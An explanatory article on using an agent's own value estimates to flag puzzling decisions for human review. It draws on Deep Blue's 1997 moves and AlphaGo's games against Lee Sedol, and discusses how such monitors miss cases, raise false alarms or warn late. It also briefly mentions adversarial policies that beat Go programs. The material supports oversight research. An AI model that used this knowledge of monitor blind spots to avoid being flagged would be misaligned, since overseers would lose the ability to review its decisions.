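# Using an agent's own value estimates to flag and investigate unexplained decisions

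## What a value estimate is and what a sudden change in it can mean

A value estimate is an artificial agent's learned prediction of how well it will do from its current situation. It may be a Go program's predicted chance of winning, such as 62%, or the predicted number of points a video-game agent has still to score. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, commonly compute a value estimate at every step because their training, and often their choice of action, depends on it. Their overseers can log it with almost no extra work.

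An agent's value estimate interests overseers because it might help them choose which decisions to investigate. Capable agents sometimes take actions that competent people cannot explain at the time. In 2016, on its way to beating the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that had a one in 10,000 chance of being used, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. An expert with enough time might work out the reason for one such action, but nobody has time to do this for every action of an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day, and most of those decisions would not be worth studying. Overseers need an easy-to-apply rule that picks out a few decisions for human examination. One obvious rule is to flag decisions where the agent's own value estimate suddenly rises or falls. Whether this is a good rule depends on what exactly the estimate measures and the various reasons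 it can change.

### Values, priors and prediction errors

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through situations (s) by taking actions (a) and collects rewards along the way. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The value of a situation, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from s onward if it follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in s, whether or not that follows the policy, and then follows the policy afterwards.

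In Go and chess, the only reward comes at the end of the game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in chess, 0 for a draw. In Go, V(s) therefore runs from −1 to +1, and adding 1 and halving the result gives a probability of winning. Silver, Huang and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that AlphaGo resigned when the value of its best action fell below −0.8, which is a 10% chance of winning.

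Such games also have an optimal value, which is the result that would follow if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute it for Go, so AlphaGo's value network, the part of the program that evaluates positions, approximates it. The network estimates the outcome of games that the program plays against itself, and those games substitute for perfect play. Both the estimate and the substitution can introduce error. When Silver and colleagues first trained the network on complete human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, and its error was about twice as large on new positions as on those it had trained on. They fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

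AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, has a single neural network with two outputs. One is the policy prior, P(s,a), the probability the network gives each possible move before any lookahead. The other is the value estimate, which comes from a part of the network called the value head.

Agents learn these estimates partly from their own inconsistencies. Suppose an agent leaves situation s, receives reward r and arrives in s′. The temporal-difference error is

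r + V(s′) − V(s),

the reward just received plus the new value estimate, minus the old one. (Many systems also multiply V(s′) by a factor slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.) A positive error means that things turned out better than the old estimate implied, and training nudges the old estimate upward. In a game with no reward until the end, the temporal-difference error between two moves is simply the change in the value estimate. A value shift is a large change of this kind.

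### How tree search turns estimates into a move

Before choosing a move, strong game programs use the network's first output to guide a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the search in AlphaGo Zero, which ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, taking about 0.4 seconds per move.

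Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of moves already explored. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest score, where

score(a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here N(s,a) is the number of visits to move a, meaning earlier simulations that went through it, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Q(s,a) is the searched value of the move so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus that grows with the policy prior and shrinks as the move collects visits. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, giving a prior for each available move and a value for the position. The program then goes back up the path, adds one visit to every move on it, and recomputes each Q as the mean of all the values found below that move. After the last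 simulation, the program plays the most visited move in serious games, but in training it sometimes picks a less visited one for variety.

An example shows how the prior steers the search. Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. A move with a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and a searched value of 0.10 scores about 0.17. An untried move with a prior of 0.001 starts from a searched value of 0 and scores 0.01. If nothing else changes, the untried move won't get its first visit until more than 10,000 simulations have passed through the position. It will get one much earlier if the searched values of the favoured moves fall below zero. A move that looked improbable therefore tends to be explored either because the search is long or because the search has found problems with the favoured moves.

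This procedure produces two numbers, and commentators call both the "win rate". The raw value is what the value head outputs for a position in one pass, with no lookahead. The searched value is an average over many later positions. KataGo, an open-source Go program that many players use for analysis, reports the two under separate names. When computing its searched value, the original AlphaGo also mixed the value network's output half and half with the results of fast, rough playouts to the end of the game.

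Lookahead greatly improves play. AlphaGo Zero's network reached a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength when it just played the move with the highest prior, and the full program with search reached 5,185. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning three games in four.

Because the search averages its evaluations, a sudden discovery can appear in the log as a gradual change. moha, a contributor to the Go forum Life in 19x19, describes a move that stands at 70% after a few thousand visits, when the search finds a refutation and the correct value is 30%. The old evaluations remain in the average, so if there were 2,000 of them and the program adds 500 new ones at 30%, the displayed figure is still 62%. KataGo's developers similarly warn that the win rate for the whole position changes more slowly than the win rate of the best move. AlphaGo Zero also keeps the relevant branch of its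 search tree from one turn to the next, including the outdated evaluations.

### Why a change is informative

If an agent's values were exact and its play perfect, V(s) would equal the highest Q(s,a) among the available actions. In a deterministic game, where each move leads to one known position, Q(s,a) is the value of that next position from the same player's side. The agent's best move would therefore leave the value unchanged, and none of its moves could raise it, because V(s) is already the value of the best move. The opponent's reply could never lower the agent's value; a perfect reply would leave it unchanged, and an error would raise it.

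Real estimates break these rules all the time, which is why they carry information. If the estimate rises after the agent's own move, the agent has revised its estimate of a position that has not improved. A fall after a move the agent had rated best is also a revision, as is a fall after the opponent's reply. A rise after the opponent's move is ambiguous, because the opponent may have blundered and the estimate may have been correct both before and after. A flag that ignores who moved will therefore catch many opponents' mistakes.

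The reasoning needs care outside games like Go. Dice, hidden cards or an unpredictable environment can change the true value even when the agent hasn't revised its judgement. So can an agent that picks its actions partly at random, because its V(s) is then an average over what it might do. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), which deals with agents built on language models, shows that in a deterministic environment the drop in value at a step equals how much worse the action taken was than the agent's own average behaviour at that point. The value can therefore drop just because the agent happened to pick one of its worse actions.

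The rule about best moves also means that value shifts can miss decisions people find puzzling. If an agent has expected to make a sacrifice for the past five moves, its value estimate already includes the benefits. The estimate therefore does not change when the agent gives up the piece, even if experts are baffled. A value shift marks a decision around which the agent's own calculations changed, which may not be a decision that puzzles people.

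### How many jumps a calibrated estimate allows

An overseer who plans to examine every large shift in a win estimate will want to know how many to expect, and there is a firm limit on that number if the estimate is calibrated in a strict sense. Forecasts are usually called calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The stricter sense requires the estimate at every step to equal the chance of winning given everything known at that moment, a condition that *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) sets out for live sports forecasts.

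It follows that the expected next estimate always equals the present one. If it did not, the forecaster could improve the present estimate at once by moving it in the predictable direction. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. Write p for the estimate at one step and p′ for the estimate at the next. Because the expected change is zero whatever has happened so far, the expected squared change is

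E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − E[p²].

When this is summed over a whole game that starts at v, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the expected square of the final estimate minus v². The final estimate is 1 or 0, so it equals its own square, and its expectation is v. The expected sum of squared changes is therefore v − v², or v(1−v).

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) builds statistical tests on this equality and illustrates it with two tosses of a fair coin and an observer who estimates the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then moves to 100% or 0%, and the squared changes sum to 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the estimate falls to 0% and stays there, which gives a sum of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

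Every jump of size d or more adds at least d² to the sum of squared changes, so the expected number of such jumps is at most v(1−v)/d². When a game starts even, at v = 0.5, at most one jump of 0.5 or more is expected. If the estimate stays at 0.5 until the final result, there is exactly one. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the limit to 25, so there may be many more jumps to investigate. An estimate that moves only in steps of 0.1 would average 25 jumps per game.

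The equality also lets an overseer check the estimate itself. Augenblick and Rabin show that a calibrated estimate starting at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of its squared changes adding up to more than about 2.07. Ten changes of 0.5 in one game would bring that sum to 2.5, which would be a good reason to suspect the estimate before suspecting any particular decision.

A single dramatic collapse proves much less. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner calculate that even under ideal step-by-step calibration, the eventual loser will have stood at 90% at some point in about 11% of games, provided neither side began above 90%. This figure assumes that the estimate moves continuously; if it moves in jumps, the share is the same or lower. They also tested ESPN's live win probabilities for American football and basketball. In 1,848 football games they detected no departure from the ideal. In 8,276 basketball games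 they found too many extreme collapses, with 6.3% of games in a range that should have held 5%. Earlier researchers had found the basketball forecasts broadly calibrated update by update, so a program's estimates can pass the ordinary calibration test and still swing too much.

This holds only for the kind of opponents and situations on which the estimate is calibrated. AlphaGo's value network learned from self-play, so the derivation doesn't carry over to an opponent who steers the game into positions that self-play seldom reached. Calibration can also fail when a network plays itself. In the forum thread that moha took part in, another player reported a test of a position that the network ELF rated at 4% for one side. When ELF played both sides, that side won 22% of 50 games. The testers had picked the position because its rating was extreme, and a third contributor pointed out that this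 exaggerates the error. Still, an 18-percentage-point gap is hard to explain by selection alone.

### Four kinds of flag

A value shift over time is the simplest flag, since it requires only a log of estimates. Opponents' errors and sharp fighting are two ordinary sources of false alarms. KataGo's network has an extra output that predicts how far its value estimate will be from the searched values of the next few turns. KataGo's developers observe that this predicted error is low in calm positions, spikes when fights break out and drops once the tactics resolve. An overseer could divide each value shift by the predicted error, so that a fall of 15 points counts for more in a calm position than during a fight.

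An overseer can instead compare the agent's value estimates, at the same moment, for the action it chose and the action a human expected. Go players make this kind of comparison when they review a game by computer. A post in *Help understanding the computer analysis output* explains that on the Online Go Server, a label of −8.0 on a move means it would lower the player's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, for example from 74.6% to 66.6%. If the agent rates its own choice much higher than the expected move, the reviewer has reason to look for what is wrong with the expected move. If the two estimates are nearly equal, there may be little to explain. This comparison can flag a long-planned sacrifice, which a check for sudden changes in value would miss.

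Evaluating the move an observer expected also takes more work, because someone has to specify that move and the search has to give it enough visits. In a sample of output in KataGo's documentation, 495 of 500 visits go to a single move, and the alternatives listed get one or two each. A searched value based on one visit is just a raw value. KataGo partly addresses both problems. A second model, trained on human games, predicts what players of a given rank would do, and a setting devotes about half the search to such moves without letting them bias the main evaluation.

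Disagreement between the policy prior and the search can also flag a decision. KataGo's training measures this disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each move's share of the search is multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that share to the move's prior, and the results are added up. If the whole search settles on one move, the divergence is 0.69 when that move's prior is one half and 9.2 when it is one in 10,000. KataGo's developers show positions with similarly low priors, in which an older network gave the correct move only 0.03% or even 0.008%.

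The meaning of a very low prior depends on where the prior came from. AlphaGo's prior came from a network that had learned to imitate strong human players, so a low value meant that few such players would consider the move. AlphaGo Zero's prior was learned from the program's own earlier searches, so a low value meant that the program had rarely favored such a move in similar positions. A move that looks bizarre to people may therefore have a high prior in AlphaGo Zero.

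The remaining comparison is between the raw value and the searched value of one position. Both describe the same board, so an opponent's blunder on the previous move cannot explain a difference between them. A wide gap means that the search has found something that a single pass of the network missed. KataGo computes this gap to correct its evaluation of similar local patterns elsewhere in the search. Agreement between the two values does not show that they are right, because the searched value is an average of the same network's outputs. If the network misjudges every position that the search reaches, the two values can match and both be wrong.

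AlphaGo used a check similar to these flags. When its most visited move differed from its highest-valued move, it extended the search without needing human review.

### Missed cases, false alarms and lead time

A missed case is a decision that deserved examination but wasn't flagged. A false alarm is a flagged decision in which examination finds nothing worth knowing. Loosening the threshold reduces missed cases but adds false alarms, which can far outnumber the real cases when those are rare. Suppose 10 decisions in 10,000 deserve examination, and a flag catches 8 of them but also fires on 1% of the rest. Reviewers then receive about 108 cases, of which about 100 are false alarms.

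Counting these errors takes planning, because after an intervention we usually can't observe what would have happened without it. To save time during training, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked hopeless, and its designers wanted fewer than 5% of resignations to be in games it could still have won. To measure the error rate, they turned resignation off in 10% of games, played those games to the end, and used the results to set the resignation threshold.

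Differences in episode length can also make a flag look more accurate than it is. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) gives an example from a robot benchmark, where successful attempts stop as soon as the task is done and failed ones run to the time limit. Successes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures 28, and the number of steps alone separated the two groups perfectly. This inflates the results of any alarm scored by its highest reading over the whole attempt, because a longer attempt has more chances to produce a high reading. *EgoOddball* (2026) mentions a task-progress monitor that scored 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.637 under a control for early exposure. A fair test compares successes and failures after the same number of steps.

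Lead time is the interval between the flag and the point at which it is too late to act on it. For a single move, that point is the move itself, while for a whole game it may be the last moment when a better plan would still have saved it. Many monitors give no lead time. The one in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. A value estimate can also fall well after the mistake that caused the trouble, so *RoboValue* (2026) tests whether the steepest fall in a robot's value estimate lines up with the onset of the error. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* separates the step at which an agent lost its task from the first visible symptom, such as a failing software test. If the value estimate falls at the earlier step, the overseer gains the time between the two. If it falls only with the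 symptom, the overseer can still use the flag to choose cases to study afterwards, but it gives no warning beyond what the failing test already gives.

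## Surprising moves by Deep Blue and AlphaGo, and what their logs showed

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in New York in May 1997, gave each position it examined a score, called its evaluation. People built most of this evaluation, and the machine did not learn to predict its own success. In *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006), Campbell, one of the machine's designers, said its chips could recognise perhaps 8,000 patterns on the board. The team chose a value for each pattern from experience, watched the machine play, and changed the values that seemed to cause bad moves. The score measured advantage in hundredths of a pawn rather than the probability of winning, so 65 in the machine's logs means an advantage of about two-thirds of a pawn.

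The match is still a useful first case because several of Deep Blue's moves baffled the best player in the world, and IBM eventually published logs of the evaluations behind them.

### A random move in game 1

Kasparov won the first game. On its 44th move, in a bad position, Deep Blue moved a rook to d1, and the game ended one move later. In his book *Behind Deep Blue*, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chips, blames a bug. According to passages quoted in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the program was going to play a different rook move that would have prolonged the game. The bug was in the code that managed thinking time, and a member of the team fixed it that night. It had already made a smaller version of the machine play a random move in a training game and lose a pawn for nothing.

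The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* also reports the claim that Kasparov mistook the random move for a deeper strategy. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the bug. The chess programmer hyatt, who had proofread Hsu's manuscript, at first dismissed the whole story in the forum thread. He accepted the bug after another contributor quoted the book, but still doubted that it had affected Kasparov, because he had never seen Kasparov mention such an effect.

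This move did not come from the evaluation, so the evaluation could not explain it. A much simpler check would have caught it by comparing the move the machine played with the move its search ranked first.

### The moves that looked human

In the second game, Deep Blue had White and was pressing Kasparov hard by move 36. The obvious continuation was to bring the queen to b6 and win pawns. Grandmasters in the audience predicted it, according to The Independent's *Chess* column, and most chess programs of the time would have taken the pawns. Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns instead (36.axb5). On the next move it put its bishop on e4 (37.Be4), blocking the pawn advance that was Kasparov's only real chance of counterplay. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reprints notes by the grandmaster John Nunn, who thought that taking the pawns would have allowed that advance.

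Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he accused the Deep Blue team of cheating by secretly using a grandmaster. *A LETTER FROM GARY KASPAROV* (1997) reports that he spoke of moves "which a normal computer would never make". His camp also worried about the time Deep Blue took. In *A new era*, Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich recall that it had been spending three or four minutes on every move until it took fifteen over its 35th.

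The log for move 37, which hyatt posted in the forum thread, shows why Deep Blue chose the bishop move. Deep Blue searched each position to increasing depths and recorded a score for its best move at each depth. At depths 9 and 10, its best move was the expected queen move, with scores of 53 and 55. At depth 11, the queen move's score dropped to 32 and the bishop move scored 37, so Deep Blue played the bishop move. hyatt ran the same position through his own program, Crafty, on newer hardware. The queen move fell from 1.13 pawns to 0.51, and within half a minute Crafty had switched to the bishop move at 0.70. hyatt thought Kasparov had miscalculated in believing that the queen move won a pawn.

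The evaluation helped explain this decision only because the log kept scores from the middle of the search, including the falling score of the queen move that Deep Blue rejected. A log with one final score per turn would have recorded 37 and left out that drop.

The pawn exchange one move earlier took much longer to explain. *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5* (Mader, 2006) estimates that Deep Blue examined about 55 billion positions in almost seven minutes before playing the exchange. Mader then gave the position to two leading programs of 2006 and let each examine more positions than that, which took Fritz 9 about 21 hours and Deep Shredder 9 about 47. Both still chose the queen move, though its score fell as they searched deeper, from a peak of 2.00 pawns to 1.04 in Fritz and from 1.39 to 0.52 in Shredder. Mader thought this very odd. In 2015, Albert Silver reported that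 the top programs of the day, Houdini, Stockfish and Komodo, all chose Deep Blue's move, which Komodo scored at 0.84. The move at the centre of the cheating accusation was therefore strong, though Komodo found a similar advantage for White after the queen move, as long as the bishop went to e4 next.

Kasparov trusted Deep Blue's last move of the game, rook to a6, enough to resign. Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* describes the final position as possibly drawn, and Hsu's book discusses the rook move under the heading "A Bad Move That Wins". Two sound moves had surprised Kasparov during the game, but he did not question this doubtful one.

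The logs could not settle the argument during the match, because Kasparov did not have them. IBM released them publicly only after it had retired the machine, about three years later according to Mader. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked with the team, wrote in a comment under Albert Silver's article that IBM had given him copies in 1997. Another reader objected that IBM could have edited the logs before printing them, and that only a demonstration by the machine itself would have proved anything. That objection is fair for any agent whose owner alone holds its records. In this case, later programs have provided much of the evidence that a demonstration would have given. Campbell said in 2005 that modern computers could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue played, given enough time.

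### Extra time when the evaluation fell

Deep Blue's software searched for longer when its evaluation of a position got worse. Campbell told Spicer that the program allotted a certain amount of time to each move, and if things were going wrong when that time ran out, it kept searching for a way to resolve the problem, up to a final cutoff. This is an early use of a value drop as a trigger, though the drop only extended the search and did not alert a human.

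The log of game 4 contains what looks like an example of the extra-time rule. Albert Silver (2014), *Komodo 8*, includes extracts showing that before its 24th move, Deep Blue was considering advancing a pawn in front of its own king. The move's score fell from 71 at one search depth to 56 at the next. Deep Blue spent over nine minutes on the decision, longer than on any other move in the game, and then played the pawn move. The log doesn't record a reason for the delay, so the connection with the extra-time rule is an inference. Nunn called the move "very ugly". Seventeen years later, Komodo 8 also chose it and evaluated the position as modestly better for White.

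The same rule could have caused the fifteen-minute pause in game 2. If so, the pause that made Kasparov's camp suspicious was an automatic response to a falling score.

During development, the team also had a person flagging moves. Benjamin played against the machine every day and reported any move that struck him as suspicious, including moves that it never played but that appeared briefly in its printed forecast of the game. The team then had to find the cause of each one. Sometimes the search was at fault, sometimes the evaluation was, and sometimes Benjamin was wrong and the move was good. Campbell remembered the work as slow and painful, and it took the vast majority of his time.

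Campbell also recalled that the team would often take a strange move for a bug, investigate at length, and discover that every alternative lost or was clearly worse. This happened more often as the programs became stronger, until a strange move was almost always a good one. An overseer who investigates whatever surprises the experts can therefore expect to find fewer faults per investigation as an agent improves. The absence of strange moves doesn't prove that a program is sound, either. Campbell said that Deep Blue tended to play reasonable chess even with horrendous programming errors, because its search made up for them.

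### AlphaGo's move 37

Campbell theorized that people miss good moves that a machine finds because they rule out most possible moves before considering them. This nearly always works, but it sometimes discards a good move. Deep Blue's search had no such gaps, but AlphaGo's search was filtered in a somewhat similar way, because its human-trained policy prior steered it away from moves that strong players would seldom make. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, in Seoul in March 2016, AlphaGo played a move that this prior had almost excluded.

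Move 37, counting both players' stones, was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge of the board. Players normally make one on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third, but AlphaGo played on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth. Professionals generally avoided this because it lets the opponent take territory along the fourth line, which they considered too much to give away.

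Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently assuming someone had relayed the move incorrectly. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo a few months earlier, said it was not a human move, and soon afterwards called it beautiful. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply, and AlphaGo went on to win the game.

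David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, later examined the program's calculations to see where the move had come from. He found that the policy prior's estimate of the chance that a human would play it was about one in 10,000.

Many retellings wrongly describe this figure as AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning, or of the chance that the move would work. AlphaGo was set to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%, so an estimate of one in 10,000 would have made it resign immediately.

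### How a search can choose a one-in-10,000 move

Some illustrative numbers show how a move with a tiny prior can still win, even though its exploration bonus in the tree search is proportional to that prior. Let the exploration constant be 5. After 100,000 simulations, a move with a prior of 0.0001 that the search has never tried has a bonus of

5 × 0.0001 × √100,000 ≈ 0.16.

Whether that is enough for the search to visit the untried move depends on the other moves' scores. Suppose the leading move has a prior of 0.5, a searched value of 0.10 and 60% of all visits. Its many visits have shrunk its bonus to about 0.02, giving it a score of about 0.12. If the untried move starts from a value of 0, its score catches up after about 55,000 simulations, and the search then visits it for the first time.

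The prior matters much less after that first visit, which halves the improbable move's bonus to about 0.06. If the network values the resulting position at only 0.05, the move's score drops to 0.11, and the search doesn't visit it again until about 69,000 simulations have run. If the network values the position at 0.20, the score rises to 0.26 and the search visits the move again immediately. As long as further visits keep the average near 0.20, nearly all the remaining simulations go to this move. By the 100,000th simulation, it has about 45,000 visits, against 33,000 for the earlier favourite, and the program plays it.

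*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) argues that the move must have had a very high value to overcome such a low prior. From the arithmetic, it seems enough for the search to run until it tries the move once and for the move then to look better than its rivals, not necessarily by much. In this example, an average of 0.13 would have been enough, which is only 0.03 above the leading move, or 1.5 percentage points in the chance of winning.

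The post's explanation of where the move's high value came from is more persuasive. AlphaGo's prior and fast playouts were both derived from human games, so they were unlikely to rate a move highly if humans did not play it. The high rating probably came from the value network, which had learned from self-play. If AlphaGo were trained again, it might never explore such positions in self-play and so might not find the move.

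### What later programs make of it

KataGo learned from self-play, so its prior doesn't reflect how rarely humans play the move. One of its recent networks gives the fifth-line shoulder hit a prior of about 25% before any search, some 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure for the same move on the same board. If the whole search settled on the move, the divergence between search and prior would be about 9.2 with AlphaGo's prior and 1.4 with KataGo's. A flag based on the prior would have caught the move immediately in AlphaGo but probably missed it in KataGo. AlphaGo's low prior measured how far the move departed from human habits, which is useful to an overseer who wants to know what people will fail to understand.

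Strong modern programs also give nearly the same evaluation before and after move 37 and over the next two or three moves. Move 37 was good and Lee's reply was sound, but both players had other options that were about as good. Deep Blue's pawn exchange was also a good move with good alternatives.

This limits what an investigation could discover. No hidden tactic explains the move, and strong players can follow the sequences that result from it. It is harder to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later, given everything else on the board. A value estimate expresses that judgement as a number but does not include the reasons for it. If investigators had compared the estimates for the chosen move and the one a professional expected, they would have found a small difference and little to investigate.

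A rule that flags value shifts would probably not have flagged move 37. AlphaGo's win estimate could have risen when its search found the move, but for a rise of 10 percentage points, the move would have had to be worth 0.20 more, on a scale from −1 to 1, than anything the search had found before. That is unlikely, because several other moves are about as good in analysis by later programs, though their evaluations are not AlphaGo's own.

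## Two apparent blunders by AlphaGo and what its win estimate did

AlphaGo's only loss in its five games against Lee Sedol came in game 4, on 13 March 2016, after a mistake that did not show in its win estimate for eight moves. In game 5, two days later, AlphaGo let a group of its own stones die, and observers suspected a second collapse. The estimate barely changed, and AlphaGo won. DeepMind's commentator took the steady estimate as a sign that the program had not been confused, but the estimate had also been steady just after the mistake in game 4.

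### Moves 78 to 87 of game 4

Lee had White in game 4, so he played the even-numbered moves and AlphaGo played the odd-numbered ones. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). It had built a large area in the centre that Lee needed to break into.

At move 78, Lee played a wedge at L11, placing his stone directly between two black stones. (Letters give the column, skipping I, and numbers give the row.) Michael Redmond called the move brilliant. AlphaGo's policy prior had given it almost no probability. Google put the chance of anyone playing it at one in 10,000, the same figure as for AlphaGo's own move 37 in game 2.

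AlphaGo answered at K10. The better reply was L10, directly below the wedge, which would have threatened to capture Lee's stone at once. Over the following moves, Lee's stones in the centre broke out. AlphaGo played N8 on move 83, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes moves 79 to 87 as a run of AlphaGo moves that experts considered poor.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, tweeted during the game that the mistake was at move 79 but that AlphaGo came to that realisation only around move 87. He then clarified that by "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which was "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87" (NPR, 2016).

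A loss from 70% is unremarkable on its own, since a calibrated 70% forecast fails three times in ten. But AlphaGo's estimate collapsed only after it had played the mistake at move 79 and three more moves, 81, 83 and 85. Hassabis gave no figures for the moves between 79 and 87, so the estimate may have slipped a little earlier, but a flag triggered only by a large fall would have appeared at move 87. An overseer who then examined only the latest decision would have missed the mistake. To find it, a reviewer has to work back through the game and re-evaluate each position with a longer search or a different program.

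The value network seems to have rated these positions too highly. Averaging in tree search can also delay a fall in the win estimate, but it probably wasn't the main cause here, because Hassabis was describing the network's own output.

AlphaGo's resignation rule triggered far later, after Lee's move 180, about a hundred moves after the mistake. For this match, the rule's threshold was a 20% win estimate, instead of the 10% in the published design. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* confirms that AlphaGo's estimate was below 20% at that point.

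### Whether AlphaGo could have answered the wedge

On the day of the game, apetresc (2016) asked other players on the forum Life in 19x19 whether the wedge worked against the best defence, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. The professional analyses they collected suggest that it did not. Kim Myungwan, commentating for the American Go Association, found no good continuation for White after L10. Zhang Dongyue looked for a White continuation in a video review and found none, and Cho Hyeyeon also concluded that the wedge failed. One forum member posted a sequence in which White escaped, then noticed a stronger reply for Black.

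In another analysis quoted in the thread, the game was still close after L10, so the correct reply may not have won easily. Lee said that he had searched for another move and found none, and that the praise for this one puzzled him. Solomon argued in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that the wedge was White's best move rather than a trick, and that it was also the move most likely to draw a mistake. L10 was also hard to see, and An Younggil, another professional, admitted that he had missed it while watching.

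Later programs handled the wedge with mixed success. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviewed the game with KataGo and reported that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead for Black after the wedge. Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, did less well. When a Go player gave one of its smaller networks the position before move 78, the network estimated Black's chance of winning at above 80% and never explored the wedge in about five million simulations. After the wedge was played, Leela Zero chose AlphaGo's reply at K10, even after a million simulations. It matched AlphaGo's moves until move 83, where it played L14 instead of N8.

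Leela Zero learned without human games, so its failure suggests that AlphaGo's human training data was not the only reason for the blind spot. It also shows the danger of using a similar program to check a decision, since this network would have rated AlphaGo's move 79 as fine.

Leela Zero played both sides from move 83 to the end, and Black won. If Black could still win after K10, AlphaGo may have lost through several mistakes, and a fairly high estimate just after move 79 may have been partly justified. One game is weak evidence for this, especially when the same network plays both sides and may misjudge White's chances as badly as Black's. But it is a reason to treat the eight-move delay as approximate, since that figure depends on Hassabis's dating of the mistake. If the decisive error came at move 83, the estimate was still four moves late.

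### Why the estimate fell late

Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, discussed the failure in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. The thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (wineandgolover, 2016) includes notes on the talk and the text of Huang's slide, which offered two possible explanations, each with a question mark. One was a horizon effect, in which a move's consequences lie deeper than the search can reach. The other was that the value network was weak because it had seen too few similar positions in training.

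These explanations are compatible, because the estimate could stay near 70% only if the search stopped before reaching the refutation and the value network misevaluated the positions where the search stopped. A value network is supposed to make up for a limited search by evaluating those positions. If it had evaluated them correctly, AlphaGo wouldn't have needed to read the sequence to its end.

The wedge's low prior probably made the search shallower. Uberdude, a strong amateur in the thread with Solomon, suggested that AlphaGo had little earlier analysis to build on. AlphaGo could reuse the part of its search tree that followed the opponent's actual move. If it had run 100,000 simulations on its previous turn, an expected reply with 60% of the visits would leave 60,000 to reuse, while a reply with a prior of one in 10,000 might leave none.

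AlphaGo nevertheless spent only its usual minute or so on move 79. Another contributor, yoyoma, posted a chart of the thinking times and doubted that a longer search would have helped, because the estimate stayed high for several more turns. Leela Zero's million simulations support that view.

The chart also shows that AlphaGo took longer on move 87. yoyoma suggested that it spent extra time when its evaluation changed suddenly, much as Deep Blue had. AlphaGo's published rule, which extended the search when the most visited move differed from the highest-valued one, could have had the same effect. Either rule works only if the search finds a problem, and at move 79 it had not found one.

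A flag for opponent moves to which the prior assigned a very low probability would have fired at move 78, before AlphaGo made its mistake. An overseer would then have known that AlphaGo was about to choose a move in a position its search had hardly covered, and that its value estimate deserved less trust than usual. The flag would not have shown that the next move was wrong. The number of false alarms would depend on how often strong opponents play such improbable moves, which could be measured from AlphaGo's logs.

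Huang reported that the latest version of AlphaGo answered the wedge correctly. yoyoma gathered from the talk that DeepMind had mostly trained the program more. The fix therefore does not show which explanation was right, because further training can improve both the value network and the priors that guide the search. Someone in the audience asked how many similar weaknesses remained. Researchers later trained opponents to find such weaknesses in other Go programs. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that one of the programs they beat estimated its chance of winning at 91% 25 moves before it lost a crucial group.

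### Moves 58 and 59 of game 5

DeepMind published commentaries on all five games in September 2016. Fan Hui prepared them with the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. According to Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, they include assessments AlphaGo made during play. An overseer would want a similar record, pairing an expert's account of each puzzling decision with the program's own numbers.

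Lee asked to play Black in game 5, so AlphaGo, as White, played the even-numbered moves. *Renewal*, Fan's commentary on the game, gives AlphaGo's win estimate as 56% after move 26. In the complicated fight that followed, Lee tried to capture a group of white stones. By move 57 he seemed to be in trouble. Several live commentators had found a strong continuation for White, and Fan thought the game would be over immediately if the white stones escaped. AlphaGo played a different move at 58, Lee answered with 59, and the white group was dead.

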